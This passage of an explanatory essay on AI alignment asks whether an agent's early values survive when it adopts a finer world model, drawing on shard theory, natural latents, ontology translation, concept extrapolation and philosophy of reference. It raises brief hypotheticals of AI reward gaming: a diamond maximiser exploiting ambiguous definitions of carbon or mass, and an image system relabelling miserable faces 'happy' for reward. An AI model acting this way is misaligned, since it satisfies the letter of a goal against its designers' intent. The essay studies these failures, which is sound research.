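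Genes can also influence a learned concept without specifying in advance where it will be located. Pope described an experiment in which researchers sprayed unpleasantly salty water into rats' mouths, and the rats learned to avoid the sprayer. When the researchers then injected the rats with a compound that imitates severe salt deprivation, the rats went straight to the sprayer, although all their experiences with it had been unpleasant. Pope, following the researcher Steven Byrnes, thinks the genome supplies a circuit that learns to predict the taste of salt. As it learns, this circuit becomes linked to whatever is associated with salt in the rat's world model, and another inherited circuit can make those things attractive when the rat needs salt.

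A link of this sort could survive an ontological shift because it can be learned again. If the rat came to represent the sprayer differently, the taste of salt would still train the circuit on the new representation. Human concern might stay attached to people in a similar way, with faces or voices providing the training signal instead of salt. Turner's argument does not exclude inherited machinery of this kind, and this mechanism wouldn't require the child to have known her friend under many descriptions.

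Several commenters thought the argument depended too much on the word "directly". One wrote that if human brains reliably arrive at some algorithm, the genome has in effect specified it. Another said people can disagree about whether a given method counts as direct. Others cited twin studies, which find that genes account for part of the variation in people's values. Pope accepts this, and his usual first guess is that a trait is half genetic and half environmental. He thinks genes act mainly by setting what a person finds rewarding, such as how much she enjoys sugar. If values depend on the genome's contribution, the designers of an AI system would have to supply that contribution themselves, whether or not it counts as direct.

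### Other reasons people's values might seem stable

Even if the genome contains no routine for ontological shifts, that does not show that Pope's mechanism is correct. In the worked example, a learner whose blood-test description is completely separate from the shared code still values a visit at 10 when it sees its friend's pale face, so it behaves just like a learner whose value has extended to cells. Similarly, if a child treats her friend as she always did after a biology lesson, her behavior does not show whether her value has extended to cells.

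One reason could be that she never uses the cell-level description when she makes decisions about her friend, as Pope's remark about piles of cells suggests. In the discussion of another essay by Turner, a critic argued that humans "happen to be the easy case", and that their success would carry over to a powerful machine only if one could simply search its world model for the familiar concept. Another critic attributed people's stability to their limitations. He expected that if people could raise their intelligence and modify themselves at will, different parts of them would be stable, and those parts might not include much of what they now value.

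Reward also continues after the lesson. The friend still laughs at the child's jokes, and her parents are still pleased when she is kind. Pope emphasised that the human reward system operates throughout life, and told AXRP it would be absurd for it to switch on only after childhood. He also said that people let each other know which preferences they would like each other to have. The child may therefore learn to care under the new description after she acquires it, whatever happened before. Suppose the separate learner in the worked example reads three blood tests, and its mother takes it to visit the friend each time. If each reward of 10 corrects half the remaining error, the value of a visit rises from 0 to 5, then 7.5, then 8.75. It now cares more than the learner with three everyday descriptions and a full link did at first. Someone who compared the two only at this stage could easily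 draw the wrong conclusion, so an experimenter would have to test them before any new reward arrived.

Finally, the value may depend on sensations that learning biology doesn't change. In a discussion of ontological crises, one commenter suggested that people's deepest values are feelings, such as feeling loved or safe, which the brain works out from patterns in experience. An infant might start with an inborn drive to make its caregivers smile and gradually develop a much richer sense of what being loved is like. Learning about cells doesn't change what a smile looks like. A commenter who replied to Pope's longer comment made a similar point about sex. Animals sought to reproduce long before they had complex brains, so evolution could connect later learning to the older systems behind that drive, many of which respond to states of the body. This explanation fits a child who is sitting next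 to her friend. It fits less well when a child wants her friend to move abroad for treatment, even though they will no longer see each other.

Some critics doubted that human values are stable enough to need explaining. In the later thread, one commenter remarked that physics students don't change their taste in art after a course on quantum mechanics. Another answered that gaining or losing a belief in God can change people's goals a great deal. A critic of Turner's suggested that people look back and call whatever values happened to survive their "true values". He argued that before contraception, people seemed to value sex and children as a bundle. Contraception separated the two, and many people now think the enjoyment of sex was what they valued all along, though a survey taken before contraception would have produced very mixed answers. Turner replied that the two desires probably came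 from different past rewards, so neither value had broken when contraception separated them.

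## When is an early concept sure to survive in a finer model?

In the worked example, a learner's concern for its friend extended to the blood test only if something linked the test to the shared code for "my friend is ill". Such a link requires the cell-level model to contain the information in that code. A model might predict everything the learner sees but contain nothing that corresponds to illness or to a friend. In *Natural Latents*, John Wentworth and David Lorell prove that this cannot happen for one class of concepts.

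Wentworth and Lorell's theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions but may explain them with different latent variables. Alice and Bob can also represent one learner before and after she studies biology. Wentworth and Lorell suggest a similar use for scientific theories, such as helping a physicist work out which of today's concepts a future theory is bound to keep.

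### Mediation and redundancy

Suppose a gas in a closed container has settled to an even temperature. Let X₁ be the exact state of the particles in a small region on the left, and X₂ the exact state of those in a small region on the right. The temperature is a latent variable, Λ, that helps explain both.

Λ satisfies mediation if, once the learner knows it, either region gives her no further information about the other:

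P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).

Temperature comes very close to this. Collisions scramble the particles so thoroughly that you can learn nothing about the right-hand region from the left-hand one except the temperature.

Λ satisfies redundancy if the learner could work it out from either region alone. In symbols, there are two functions, f₁ and f₂, such that

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

Temperature comes close to this too, because each region contains so many particles that a measurement of either gives almost the same answer.

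A latent variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. Most ways of describing the gas fail at least one of them. "The temperature, plus the speed of one particle on the left" satisfies mediation, but nobody could work out that particle's speed from the right-hand region. "Hotter than 20 degrees" can be worked out from either region, unless the gas is very close to 20 degrees, but it fails mediation because the two regions also share a more exact temperature.

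### The theorem and its proof

Suppose an old latent Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and a new model gives X₁ and X₂ the same probabilities as the old model but has its own latent, Γ, that also mediates between them. Wentworth and Lorell proved that Λ must be a function of Γ in every such new model if and only if Λ is natural.

A natural latent always survives because fixing the value of Γ also fixes the value of Λ. Since Γ mediates, X₁ and X₂ are independent given its value, and so are f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). But redundancy requires these two to be equal every time. Independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies, just as two separately tossed coins can always match only if each is certain to land a particular way. Each value of Γ therefore goes with exactly one value of Λ, so Λ is a function of Γ.

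The proof in the other direction uses a trivial new model whose latent is the first observation, Γ = X₁. This satisfies mediation because once X₁ is known, X₂ adds no information about it. Γ = X₂ satisfies mediation for the same reason. So if Λ is a function of every permitted Γ, it must be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone. Λ therefore satisfies redundancy, and since it already satisfied mediation, it is natural.

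Readers of *Natural Latents* pointed out that the test is for whether a concept is guaranteed to translate into every new model, so a concept that fails may still translate perfectly well into the one a learner actually adopts. They also noted that the old latent must be assumed to satisfy mediation. Otherwise a useless concept with the same value in all situations would pass, because a constant is a function of anything.

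The argument for survival relies on redundancy from the old concept, Λ, and mediation from the new model, so Λ itself doesn't have to mediate. This helps Pope's case, because a child's concept of her friend can survive even if it leaves out much that a better model would explain.

Real concepts rarely meet either condition exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version. They measure the errors in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. Let ε_med be the amount by which Γ falls short of mediation, measured by the same divergence that de Blanc used. Let ε_red be the most uncertainty about Λ that can remain after the learner has seen one of the two observations. The uncertainty about Λ that remains once she knows Γ, written H(Λ | Γ), then has an upper limit:

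H(Λ | Γ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

They illustrate this with Carol, who has a coin of unknown bias and thinks every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which is whichever of heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches, so ε_med is zero. The median of the first batch is almost redundant, because the second batch nearly always has the same one. On average, someone who saw only the second batch would have 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median.

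The limit is therefore 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits, compared with the one bit of uncertainty Carol started with. Wentworth and Lorell leave the reader to show that the limit can be halved here, because Carol can calculate the first median exactly from the first batch, so only one of the two redundancy errors is above zero. They also give a quick check on the 0.058. With 1,000 flips, the result is in doubt only if the bias lies within about 0.03 of one half. That happens about 6 per cent of the time, and the uncertainty is then about one bit.

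Suppose Carol had begun by sorting coins into those that mostly land heads and those that mostly land tails, and only later learned to think about their exact biases. A coin's old category would be very nearly a function of its bias. If she cared which pile a coin belonged to, her new model would contain almost everything she needed to keep caring about it.

### Two days with the same person

Wentworth and Lorell wrote about gases, dice and coins and did not apply the theorem to a person, so this example is an extrapolation from their conditions. Suppose a girl spends a day with a classmate when both are ten, and another day with the same classmate when both are thirty. X₁ is everything the girl observes on the first day, and X₂ is everything she observes on the second. The classmate could have been any of several hundred people, so the classmate's features carry real information.

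The closest case in their work is a system that changes at random, step by step. One of its components almost never changes, while another soon gets scrambled. They expect the lasting component to be approximately natural between an early state and a late one. A person is roughly like this.

| Feature of the classmate | Does either day alone reveal it? | Does it explain everything the two days have in common? |
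|---|---|---|
| Eye colour | Yes | No |
| What she had for lunch on the first day | No | No |
| Adult height | Only the second day does | No |
| A complete record of the first day | No | Yes |
| All her lasting features together | Nearly | Nearly |

The classmate's eye colour is redundant, which is enough for it to survive even though it isn't natural. It isn't natural because it doesn't explain why she speaks with the same accent on both days. Any later model that accounts for everything the two days have in common must still determine her eye colour, even if it describes her entirely in terms of cells and genes.

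Only the last row comes close to meeting both conditions. It covers the classmate's eye colour, her accent, the scar she got when she was six and whatever is constant in her temperament. It falls short for things that have only partly lasted. At thirty, for example, she half remembers the first day and is less shy than she was. Such things connect the two days, so a mediating latent has to include them, but they can't be determined exactly from either day alone.

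A friend often cares about things that don't last, such as whether the classmate is hungry or in pain. These fail badly over twenty years but may do much better over a few minutes, when different observations are suitable. If X₁ is a pale face and X₂ is a hoarse voice on the same afternoon, each may be enough to show that the classmate is ill. Any model that fully explains why the two occur together must then determine whether she is ill. A complete account of the infection in her body would do that, but a single blood test might not, because it might leave some of the connection between the face and the voice unexplained.

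This makes Pope's idea about many descriptions more exact. The shared code in the worked example comes close to satisfying redundancy, because each everyday description of the friend activates it. A good finer model will retain what a value attached to that code depends on, but this isn't guaranteed for a value attached only to the paleness of her face. Wentworth and Lorell also have an unproven intuition that learners that must cope with losing any one source of information will settle on natural latents.

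Everyday concepts are more complicated than eye colour. In *Why Care About Natural Latents?* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell expected concepts like "car" and "tree" to involve several latents, each natural over different parts of the world. Eisenstat's theory of condensation deals with many latents at once, and *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* shows that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case of this theory. Its example has 36 points in four clusters, which form two larger groups. One latent gives the centre of a cluster, another the centre of a group, and a third the shape that all the clusters share. A child's concepts of her own dog, of dogs and of animals form a similar hierarchy.

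Under ideal conditions, two learners who organise the same observations in this way will agree about each concept combined with all the more general ones above it. The child's "dog" would then be a function of the biologist's "dog" and "animal" combined, though perhaps not of the biologist's "dog" alone. These conditions are strict because they require a single observation to determine every latent that contributes to it. One look at a dog can show that it is a dog without showing much about what dogs in general are like.

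### Noise and disagreement

Even a little noise rules out an exact natural latent in many cases, so approximation is unavoidable here. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin toss that one person sees directly and another sees on a slightly faulty screen. One time in a hundred, the screen ignores the coin and shows heads or tails at random. The two views still share 0.955 bits of information, nearly the one bit they would share if the screen were perfect. But there is no longer anything both people can work out with certainty from their own views, so the exact shared information falls from one bit to zero.

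The essay connects this to two older quantities in information theory. Gács and Körner's common information measures the information that two people can each extract with certainty from their own observations. Wyner's measures the simplest latent that would fully explain why their observations are related. The ordinary measure of shared information is never less than the first or more than the second, and an exact natural latent exists only when all three are equal.

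The sequel, *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026), calculates the smallest possible errors when the two observations jointly follow a bell curve. It measures redundancy error as the information about the latent that one observation adds once the other is known. If the latent mediates exactly, this error grows toward half a bit as the observations become more alike, and drops to zero only when they are identical.

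Similarly, suppose Alice and Bob each roll the same biased die many times. The bias explains everything their results have in common. But if Alice could also see Bob's rolls, she would have twice as much data, which would halve the variance of her estimate of the bias. Halving the variance gives her half a bit of information, however much data she already had. If the latent is allowed to fall slightly short on both conditions, the larger of the two errors can be as small as about a fifth of a bit when the observations are nearly identical and follow a bell curve.

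For most purposes these errors matter little. After a million rolls, Alice knows the chance of a six to within about a tenth of a percentage point, and few of her decisions will depend on knowing it more precisely. Coarse concepts have even smaller errors. Carol's exact bias has the half-bit problem, but her "mostly heads" had an error of only 0.058 bits. Whether a friend is alive is also a coarse feature, and a finer model is much more likely to preserve it than exactly how contented she is.

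It is also still unknown whether, when a partly random latent is approximately natural, there is always a latent without the randomness that is approximately natural too. Wentworth and Lorell thought they had proved this, but they later found a fatal flaw in the proof.

The assumption that both models make the same predictions is a bigger problem. Wentworth and Lorell had already shown in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) that nearly the same predictions are not enough. In their counterexample, two agents consider a line that carries a million-bit message. One is almost certain that the output copies the input, while the other is almost certain that the output is random noise. Each gives the other about a one in 2⁵⁰ chance of being right, so about 50 bits of evidence, a tiny amount compared with the million in the message, would change either agent's mind. Yet the natural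 latent is the entire message for the first agent and empty for the second, because under the second agent's model the input and output have nothing in common.

A commenter doubted that this was a fault. Suppose two theories of how the brain works compete, and a short paper reports an experiment that decides between them. Neuroscientists who read it ought to change their whole way of describing the brain, though the paper contains very little information compared with a brain. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it doesn't help a learner who wants to know that her concepts will survive, because a small change in her predictions may still come with a large change in her ontology.

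Wentworth and Lorell found a partial fix. If the two agents build their latents by randomly redrawing each observation given the others, the latents still differ by about a million bits, but the agents agree to within about 100 bits on what each value of a latent implies about the message. The fix extends to other cases, though the bound weakens as the number of observations grows. In the discussion of *Natural Latents*, they added that a different version of the theory, based on Solomonoff's theory of prediction, does tolerate approximate agreement.

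For a child who learns biology, the assumption is reasonable about some things and not others. The two models need to agree only about X₁ and X₂, so she can learn microscopy and make observations that her old model never covered. Biology probably won't change what she expects about the colour of her dog's fur from one day to the next. But it will change what she expects when the dog's gums turn pale, since a vet would predict a collapse where a child would predict only sleepiness. Much of the reason for learning biology is to predict such things better, and someone who cares about a dog most wants to predict them. The guarantee is therefore weakest for some of the features that matter most to her.

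Some features are not sure to survive for a different reason. As another commenter noted, people often care about things that ordinary observations don't settle. A child wants her friend to like her, not just to act exactly as if she did. If nothing the child could observe would reveal the difference, the friend's real feelings fail the redundancy condition, and a new model could explain all the child's observations without determining what the friend feels.

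### From concepts to values

Even when the new model determines every old concept, the learner still has to carry its values over to it. Lang and Forré (2025) provide a simple way to do this in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. They wanted to infer people's values from their feedback on an AI system's behaviour, even when they misunderstand what the system did. But the same mathematics applies equally well to one learner with an old and a new ontology.

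They represent an ontology as a function λ that takes a course of events, ξ, and returns a list of numbers. Each number is the strength of one feature, such as how well fed a dog is. A value is a list of weights, R, one for each feature. The worth of a course of events is the sum of the feature strengths, each multiplied by its weight:

G(ξ) = ⟨λ(ξ), R⟩.

Let λ̂ be the new ontology, with different features and perhaps more of them. A linear ontology translation is a matrix Ψ that recovers the old features from the new ones in every possible course of events:

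Ψ∘λ̂ = λ.

Like de Blanc's φ, it runs from the new ontology to the old one. If it exists, the value carries over at once:

G(ξ) = ⟨Ψλ̂(ξ), R⟩ = ⟨λ̂(ξ), ΨᵀR⟩.

Every course of events keeps the same worth. A value that was a weighted sum of the old features becomes a weighted sum of the new ones, with weights ΨᵀR, where Ψᵀ is the matrix Ψ with its rows and columns swapped.

Suppose a child gives a weight of 2 to her dog being fed and −3 to its being in pain (the numbers are invented). Her finer model has three features: the dog's blood sugar, the fullness of its stomach and the activity of its pain nerves. If "fed" is the average of blood sugar and fullness, and "in pain" equals nerve activity, then the new weights are 1, 1 and −3. If the new features are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 one afternoon, then "fed" is 0.6 and "in pain" is 0.2. The old weights give 2 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, and the new weights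 also give 0.8 + 0.4 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.6.

Ψ exists only if each old feature is a weighted sum of the new ones, with the same weights in every situation. This can fail because the new ontology has lost information. If it lists only how many cells of each type a dog has, a living dog and one that has just died look the same, so no function of the new features can tell them apart.

An early concept can also lack a linear translation when the new features contain all the information needed to compute it. Suppose the new features are whether the heart works and whether the lungs work, each equal to 1 or 0, and the dog is alive if both work and dead otherwise. A weighted sum has to equal 0 when only the heart works, so the heart's weight must be 0. The lungs' weight must be 0 for the same reason. But then the sum is also 0 when both work, and the dog counts as dead. A learner could make a linear translation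 possible by adding a feature for the heart and lungs working together.

A natural latent guarantees only that some function exists, and that function may be of this awkward kind. But a value can survive without a complete Ψ. If the child gives no weight to her dog's pedigree, it doesn't matter that her new ontology can't express it. Lang and Forré see a striking likeness between linear translations and sparse autoencoders, tools that convert a language model's internal activity into a longer list of features, many of which people can interpret. Both this likeness and research that finds similar representations in different networks suggest that linear translation might often be possible in practice.

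The weighted sum is a strong assumption. Under shard theory, the dog's hunger might influence the child's decisions at mealtimes but hardly at all on a walk. A weighted sum can represent that only if it treats "hungry at a mealtime" as a separate feature. A value made of many context-dependent dispositions needs a translation for each context that activates them.

### Having a translation and using it

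A translation can exist even if the learner can't find it. The product of two large prime numbers determines both primes, but nobody knows a quick way to work them out on an ordinary computer. A new world model could contain the old concept in a form that is similarly hard to extract. Neither Wentworth and Lorell's theorem nor Lang and Forré's theorem limits how much computation it may take to find a translation.

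If the learner does find Ψ, she could keep calculating her old features from the new ones and leave her value as it was. She would then read a laboratory report, conclude that the dog is in pain and react as she always has. Or she could attach the value directly to the new features, with the weights ΨᵀR, and react to the report without thinking of pain at all. A programmer could compute those weights by multiplying two matrices, but a learner like the child has to acquire them from experience. If she drops the old features to save effort before she has learned the new weights, her value stops affecting her decisions, even though she knows Ψ well enough to write it down.

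Similarly, an AI system can understand human values without pursuing them. In *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, Wentworth and Lorell wrote that such a system only tracks "quoted human concepts" until it connects its own goals to them.

The theorem also applies to every learner who makes the same predictions, whatever she wants. A nurse and a torturer both need to know when someone is in pain, and they may well represent it with the same latent variable. If both later study the nervous system, the theorem guarantees that pain will still be in each one's finer model. The nurse's concern and the torturer's cruelty could both carry over to the finer model, or only one of them could.

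## Which extension of an early value is the right one?

Suppose somebody solves the utility rebinding problem, and the diamond maximiser keeps making diamonds after it learns nuclear physics. Its new model includes neutrons, which its old one did not. An ordinary carbon atom has six protons and six neutrons. Carbon-14 also has six protons and forms the same chemical bonds, but its two extra neutrons make it heavier. Should the machine count a diamond made of carbon-14 as a diamond?

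The old goal doesn't determine which extension is right. If every atom the machine had dealt with was ordinary carbon, then defining carbon as "six protons" or as "six protons and six neutrons" would fit its history equally well. The choice matters because the first definition includes carbon-14, which is radioactive. A machine that chose it might fill a warehouse with carbon-14 diamonds, and half of their atoms would turn into nitrogen in about 5,700 years.

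Arbital compared this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, meaning something people should care about a great deal. People formed their concern for persons around whole human minds, before they learned that minds have parts and that an animal can have only some of them. According to Arbital, a chimpanzee can plan and feel empathy, but it has a smaller frontal cortex than a human and no recursive language, which allows sentences inside sentences. Someone could be certain of all this and still not know how much to care about chimpanzees. Anyone who redefines "person" as a list of mental parts is answering a moral question, perhaps without noticing.

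### What the old concept already referred to

Some philosophers would say that an early value can be about something definite before anyone can describe what that thing is. In "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975), Hilary Putnam imagined a planet called Twin Earth, whose rivers contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical formula. In 1750 no chemist on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. Putnam argued that "water" on Earth nevertheless meant H₂O, because speakers had attached the word to the liquid in their own rivers and used it for anything that was the same liquid. A traveller from Earth who called the other liquid water would have been wrong, though nobody could have proved it for decades.

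Saul Kripke gave a similar account of names in his 1970 lectures, *Naming and Necessity*. When the girl's family named their puppy, the name attached to that animal and keeps referring to it, whatever the family later learns about dogs. A puppy cloned from its skin cells would be a different animal, however alike the two were.

If values work like this, the girl's value was about a particular living creature before she had heard of cells, and she only learns more about it from biology. This would give Pope's claim a clear standard of success. But the standard depends on what makes something the same as the sample, and Putnam accepted that this varies with people's interests. Chemists count carbon-14 as carbon because they classify atoms by their protons, but someone who wants diamonds to last has reason to classify atoms by their stability, and carbon-14 decays. Similarly, if human beings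 are the samples for "person", classifying by species excludes chimpanzees, while classifying by kind of mind might include them, because their minds are partly similar to ours.

Samples can also turn out to be of two kinds, as in Putnam's example of jade, a word that people had long used for two different minerals. A value may be less unified than a word. *Ah Motiva 2* (2025) argues that a single human value isn't one concept, one plan or one part of the brain. In its example, two old friends meet after a long time, and their warmth may return at once and then fade without drawing them back into the habits that once made up the friendship. If the girl's love for her dog also consists of feelings, habits and plans, these may have slightly different objects. The clone could satisfy her wish for a dog to run with on the beach, but not her wish that the first dog had lived.

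### When there were two answers all along

Hartry Field argued in "Theory Change and the Indeterminacy of Reference" (1973) that some old scientific terms had no single object. His main example was Newton's "mass". Einstein's physics contains two quantities that could be what Newton meant. One is rest mass, which doesn't depend on how fast a body is moving. The other is relativistic mass, which grows with speed:

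relativistic mass = rest mass / √(1 − v²/c²),

where v is the body's speed and c is the speed of light. Newton held that a body's momentum is its mass times its velocity, which is true only of relativistic mass. He also held that a body keeps the same mass when it speeds up, which is true only of rest mass. Field concluded that there was no fact about which of the two Newton had referred to. The word partially referred to both.

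Nobody in Newton's time could have noticed the difference between rest mass and relativistic mass. Even for a passenger in an airliner, the two differ by less than one part in a trillion. But suppose a programmer who knew only Newton's physics had told a machine to maximise the total mass of diamond in the universe. At 60 per cent of the speed of light, relativistic mass is 1.25 times rest mass. The machine could therefore raise its score by a quarter by accelerating its diamonds to that speed if "mass" meant relativistic mass, but would only waste fuel if it meant rest mass. The programmer's instruction worked well until the machine could reach such speeds, and studying her intentions might not reveal which kind of mass she meant.

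Field's treatment of such terms also suggests a rule for values. A sentence about mass is true if it holds for both quantities, false if it fails for both, and otherwise has no definite truth value. Similarly, a value would settle a case wherever all its acceptable extensions agree. The girl should feed her dog whether she values the animal, the companion or the dog's living cells. The extensions differ only in unusual cases, such as the skin cells in a dish.

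The rule needs a way to decide which extensions are acceptable, and early experience can help. Suppose the vet once took a blood sample from the girl's dog and later threw it away, and she didn't mind. The sample was full of the dog's living cells, so her reaction is evidence that she didn't value those cells for themselves, years before she could have said so. This is a good reason to think that varied early experience helps, as Pope supposes. But experience can only help choose between two extensions if it includes a situation where they would lead to different reactions. An ordinary childhood includes no situation that would show, for example, whether she cares about this particular dog or about any dog exactly like it.

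### Candidate extensions

Stuart Armstrong, formerly a senior researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, has tried to build this uncertainty into AI systems. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he said that a model "splinters" when the concepts behind a goal break down. Concept extrapolation means extending those concepts to the new situation. The cases range from trivial ones, such as whether a car painted a new colour is still a car, to changes of ontology where it isn't clear what to do.

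Armstrong thought that some concepts have only one real successor and others have several. Temperature has at least two, the quantity in modern physics and the feeling of being hot or cold. He told Filan that there had not really been alternative ways to carry energy and inertial mass over into relativity, but added that physics might be a misleading example because physicists may have discarded other options. Field's example supports this caveat, since most physicists now use "mass" for rest mass alone.

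One of Armstrong's examples is a system that earns reward for images of smiling people. Every smiling image has the word "happy" written on it, and every unsmiling one has the word "sad", so the system has no need to distinguish the smile from the word. Then it learns to change the text and can produce a miserable face labelled "happy". Armstrong wants the system to notice at this point that the two features no longer always occur together, and to generate a separate candidate for what its reward was about.

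The number of candidate extensions isn't obvious. Armstrong described a simple task in which each image contains either two zeros or two ones, with one digit above the other. A person sees two features, the top digit and the bottom digit. But a classifier could succeed by looking at the upper left curve of one zero, and there are hundreds of such details. New images show which of them matter. If the system starts to see a zero above a one, it should treat the top and bottom digits as separate features. If it sees digits whose left and right halves don't match, it should treat the halves as separate features. The possible extensions can't be listed from the old value alone, because the learner needs the new world model to find out which features can vary independently.

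The system must then choose one of the candidates. Armstrong mentioned relying on human feedback, idealising that feedback in ways people would approve of, and taking the most likely candidate at each step, but he said that nobody yet knew which method would work best. A cautious system could instead choose the plan whose worst score across the candidates is highest. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the diamond maximiser can make either 100 tonnes of ordinary diamond or 300 tonnes of carbon-14 diamond. If it assigns a 50% chance to carbon-14 counting, the second plan has an expected score of 150, so a machine that maximises the expected score will choose it. A cautious machine compares the worst scores, 100 and zero, and makes ordinary diamond.

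Caution works here because one of the plans is acceptable on both readings. There may be no such plan for chimpanzees. If they count as persons, experimenting on them is a grave wrong, and if they don't, a ban might let people die for too little reason. Caution also gets harder as the number of readings grows, because eventually every plan scores terribly on at least one of them. Armstrong said that his own formal framework makes it easy to construct cases where concept extrapolation fails because there are too many options and mistakes are too harmful.

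The machine could ask people instead, if it can still find them in its new model. But Armstrong doubted that there is a "true essence of human value" for people to describe. People's values often contradict one another, and someone asked about chimpanzees may be making up her mind as she answers. Asking would help the girl even less, because her parents can tell her what they would want for the cells in the dish, but Pope's claim is about what she herself cares about.

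### Simpler values

Richard Ngo expects learners to reorganise their own values. His 2023 post *Value systematization* defines this process as an agent learning to represent its previous values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. His clearest example is utilitarianism. Utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as other people but come to care mainly about welfare, which explains many of those intuitions. Someone who once valued honesty for its own sake might then decide that it matters only for its effects, and start to lie when lying is useful.

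An agent that systematises its values has to balance simplicity against conservatism, Ngo's word for preserving the values and goals it already has. He thought discussions of shards had overlooked how far systematising could go, since a negotiation between shards might leave some with almost no power. But he didn't think early values were bound to be lost. He expected early human-level AI systems to be more conservative than people, because human brains are more limited in size and data and so need to simplify more.

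Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment, objected in the comments that an agent has no reason to make this trade. If it values three things for their own sake and a fourth summarises them, it can use the fourth to make quick decisions and still care about the original three. He thought apparent systematisation is mostly translation from one level of a world model to another. As in de Blanc's method, the agent values a broad state by averaging over the detailed states that might correspond to it.

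An agent that cares only about its friends Alice and Bob can use such averages to work out which state of the economy would be best for them. It will then favour a strong economy, but only for their sake. Ruthenis suggested that people come to value a strong economy for its own sake because they reason about the economy so often that they forget why it mattered.

Ngo replied that learning a broader concept often changes the narrower ones. Before Darwin, people had a vague idea, mixed up with their religious beliefs, that animals were well fitted to their surroundings. Evolutionary theory gave people a clearer concept of fitness and showed that the old one had never quite made sense. Ngo thought that many values are similarly vague, and that a capable mind will want to tidy them up.

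Ruthenis then considered a friend whose personality you understand correctly, though you may know nothing about the cells that implement their mind or how their job affects society. He claimed that learning about either would leave the shape of your love unchanged unless you already had preferences about cells or society. He allowed for one exception, when the discovery brings the love into conflict with something else you value, such as finding out that your friend's job hurts other people you care about.

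Ngo answered that he "totally" agreed. His own claim was about agents that value simplicity, or that have an incomplete ontology and want clear preferences over a wide range of situations. So the two positions are closer than they first seem, and each fits a different kind of case. Ruthenis's argument is convincing when the early model is accurate enough for the decision at hand, as a child's everyday model of her friend is when she decides whether to visit her. But that model gives the child very little help in deciding whether a friend whose heart beats after her brain has stopped working is still there to be visited. The early concept is incomplete for that case, and the child will have to add something to it.

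Ngo and Ruthenis disagreed about whether a person's value changes when she rethinks what it applies to. Ngo imagined someone who wants a particular gear to keep turning but realises that it is always losing atoms and gaining new ones. She finds it simpler to care about whichever gear moves the piston, so she no longer minds if an engineer swaps the original for a copy. Ruthenis called this reflection, not a change of value. On his account, she had only guessed at what she valued, and thinking about a swap led her to a better guess. She would behave the same way on both accounts, so an observer couldn't tell them apart without an independent record of what she valued at the start.

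Her own description of her values may not settle the question either. Another commenter argued that someone who writes down a simple set of principles has only drawn a map of her values, and may feel bad when following the map goes against them.

### A change for a reason

Derek Parfit reported a much larger change in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He had once believed that his existence was a deep further fact, beyond his body, brain and experiences. He came to think that a person's existence consists only in such things and the relations between them, a view he called reductionism. He therefore argued that psychological continuity, not identity, is what matters in survival. This continuity is the chain of memories, intentions and character traits that links a person to her future self.

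In one of his arguments, Parfit imagines that surgeons divide his brain and transplant each half into a different body. If only one transplant had succeeded, he would have counted that as surviving. If both succeed, each of the resulting people remembers his life and has his character. They can't both be him, because they are two different people. But his relation to each of them contains everything it would have contained if the other transplant had failed, and a double success can hardly be as bad as death. So he could lose his identity and keep what he had reason to care about.

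Parfit found this liberating. Other people seemed closer to him, and he wrote that he was "less concerned about the rest of my own life" and more concerned about the lives of others. Arbital described the opposite reaction to a similar discovery: some people hear that reality is only atoms and the void, and feel that love and even persons have no place in it. Arbital's explanation was that their desires respond to the brain's usual way of representing people, not to a picture of atoms, much as nothing in a world of quarks counts as a diamond under the diamond maximiser's utility function.

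Both reactions follow a change of ontology, but only Parfit gave an argument for his. He identified a belief that his old concern depended on, explained why he thought it false, and found something in the new picture that still deserved the concern. His argument also starts from a judgement his earlier self could have shared, that one successful transplant would be survival. The change therefore looks like a reasoned revision, though it would fail a test that required unchanged values.

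It doesn't follow that everyone who accepts reductionism should change as Parfit did. He was describing only himself, and whether belief in no self affects other people this way is an empirical question. Mark Johnston objected in "Human Concerns Without Superlative Selves" (1997) that ordinary concern for oneself and one's friends never rested on a belief in deep further facts. He also argued against the idea that a thing can matter only if the facts that make it up matter. If people are made of particles, and no particle matters in itself, that idea would imply that nobody matters. The girl can likewise care about her dog without caring about any of its individual cells.

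### What to decide before a test

An experimenter who decides what counts as correct only after seeing the results can explain almost any result. She can call the learner's value robust if it stays the same, or say the learner has reflected if it changes. So she has to list beforehand what the early value was about, along with every other description of it that fits the learner's early experience equally well. For the diamond maximiser, the list would include both definitions of carbon.

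The cases on which all the descriptions agree can then have right and wrong answers. Arbital proposed a similar separation between the formal part of the problem, such as how a machine would redefine carbon if carbon-12 were the only kind, and the classification of unusual cases. When the descriptions disagree, the experimenter can record which answer the learner chooses, or count it as a success if the learner notices the ambiguity and asks, but she can't mark one answer wrong unless she has a separate reason for preferring the other.

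She also has to say which discoveries would justify a change. If the learner finds out that something its value depended on doesn't exist, it may have good reason to revise the value. If it merely adopts a finer description of something that still exists, and then stops protecting that thing, the value has failed to extend. Unlike the case of the cloned puppy, the laboratory report about anaemia has a right answer, because the girl should want her dog treated whether she values the animal, its company or its living cells.

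## Do people's values change when they learn what people and animals are made of?

Turner's observation that children still care about animals after learning about cells is plausible, but he did not measure how much they cared beforehand. A direct test would measure children's concern for animals, teach some of the children about cells, and then measure the whole group's concern again. In closely related studies, some psychologists have traced what happens to children's early ideas about living things, and others have recorded how adults feel about people just after hearing those people's behaviour explained by genes or brain activity.

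### Concern before biology

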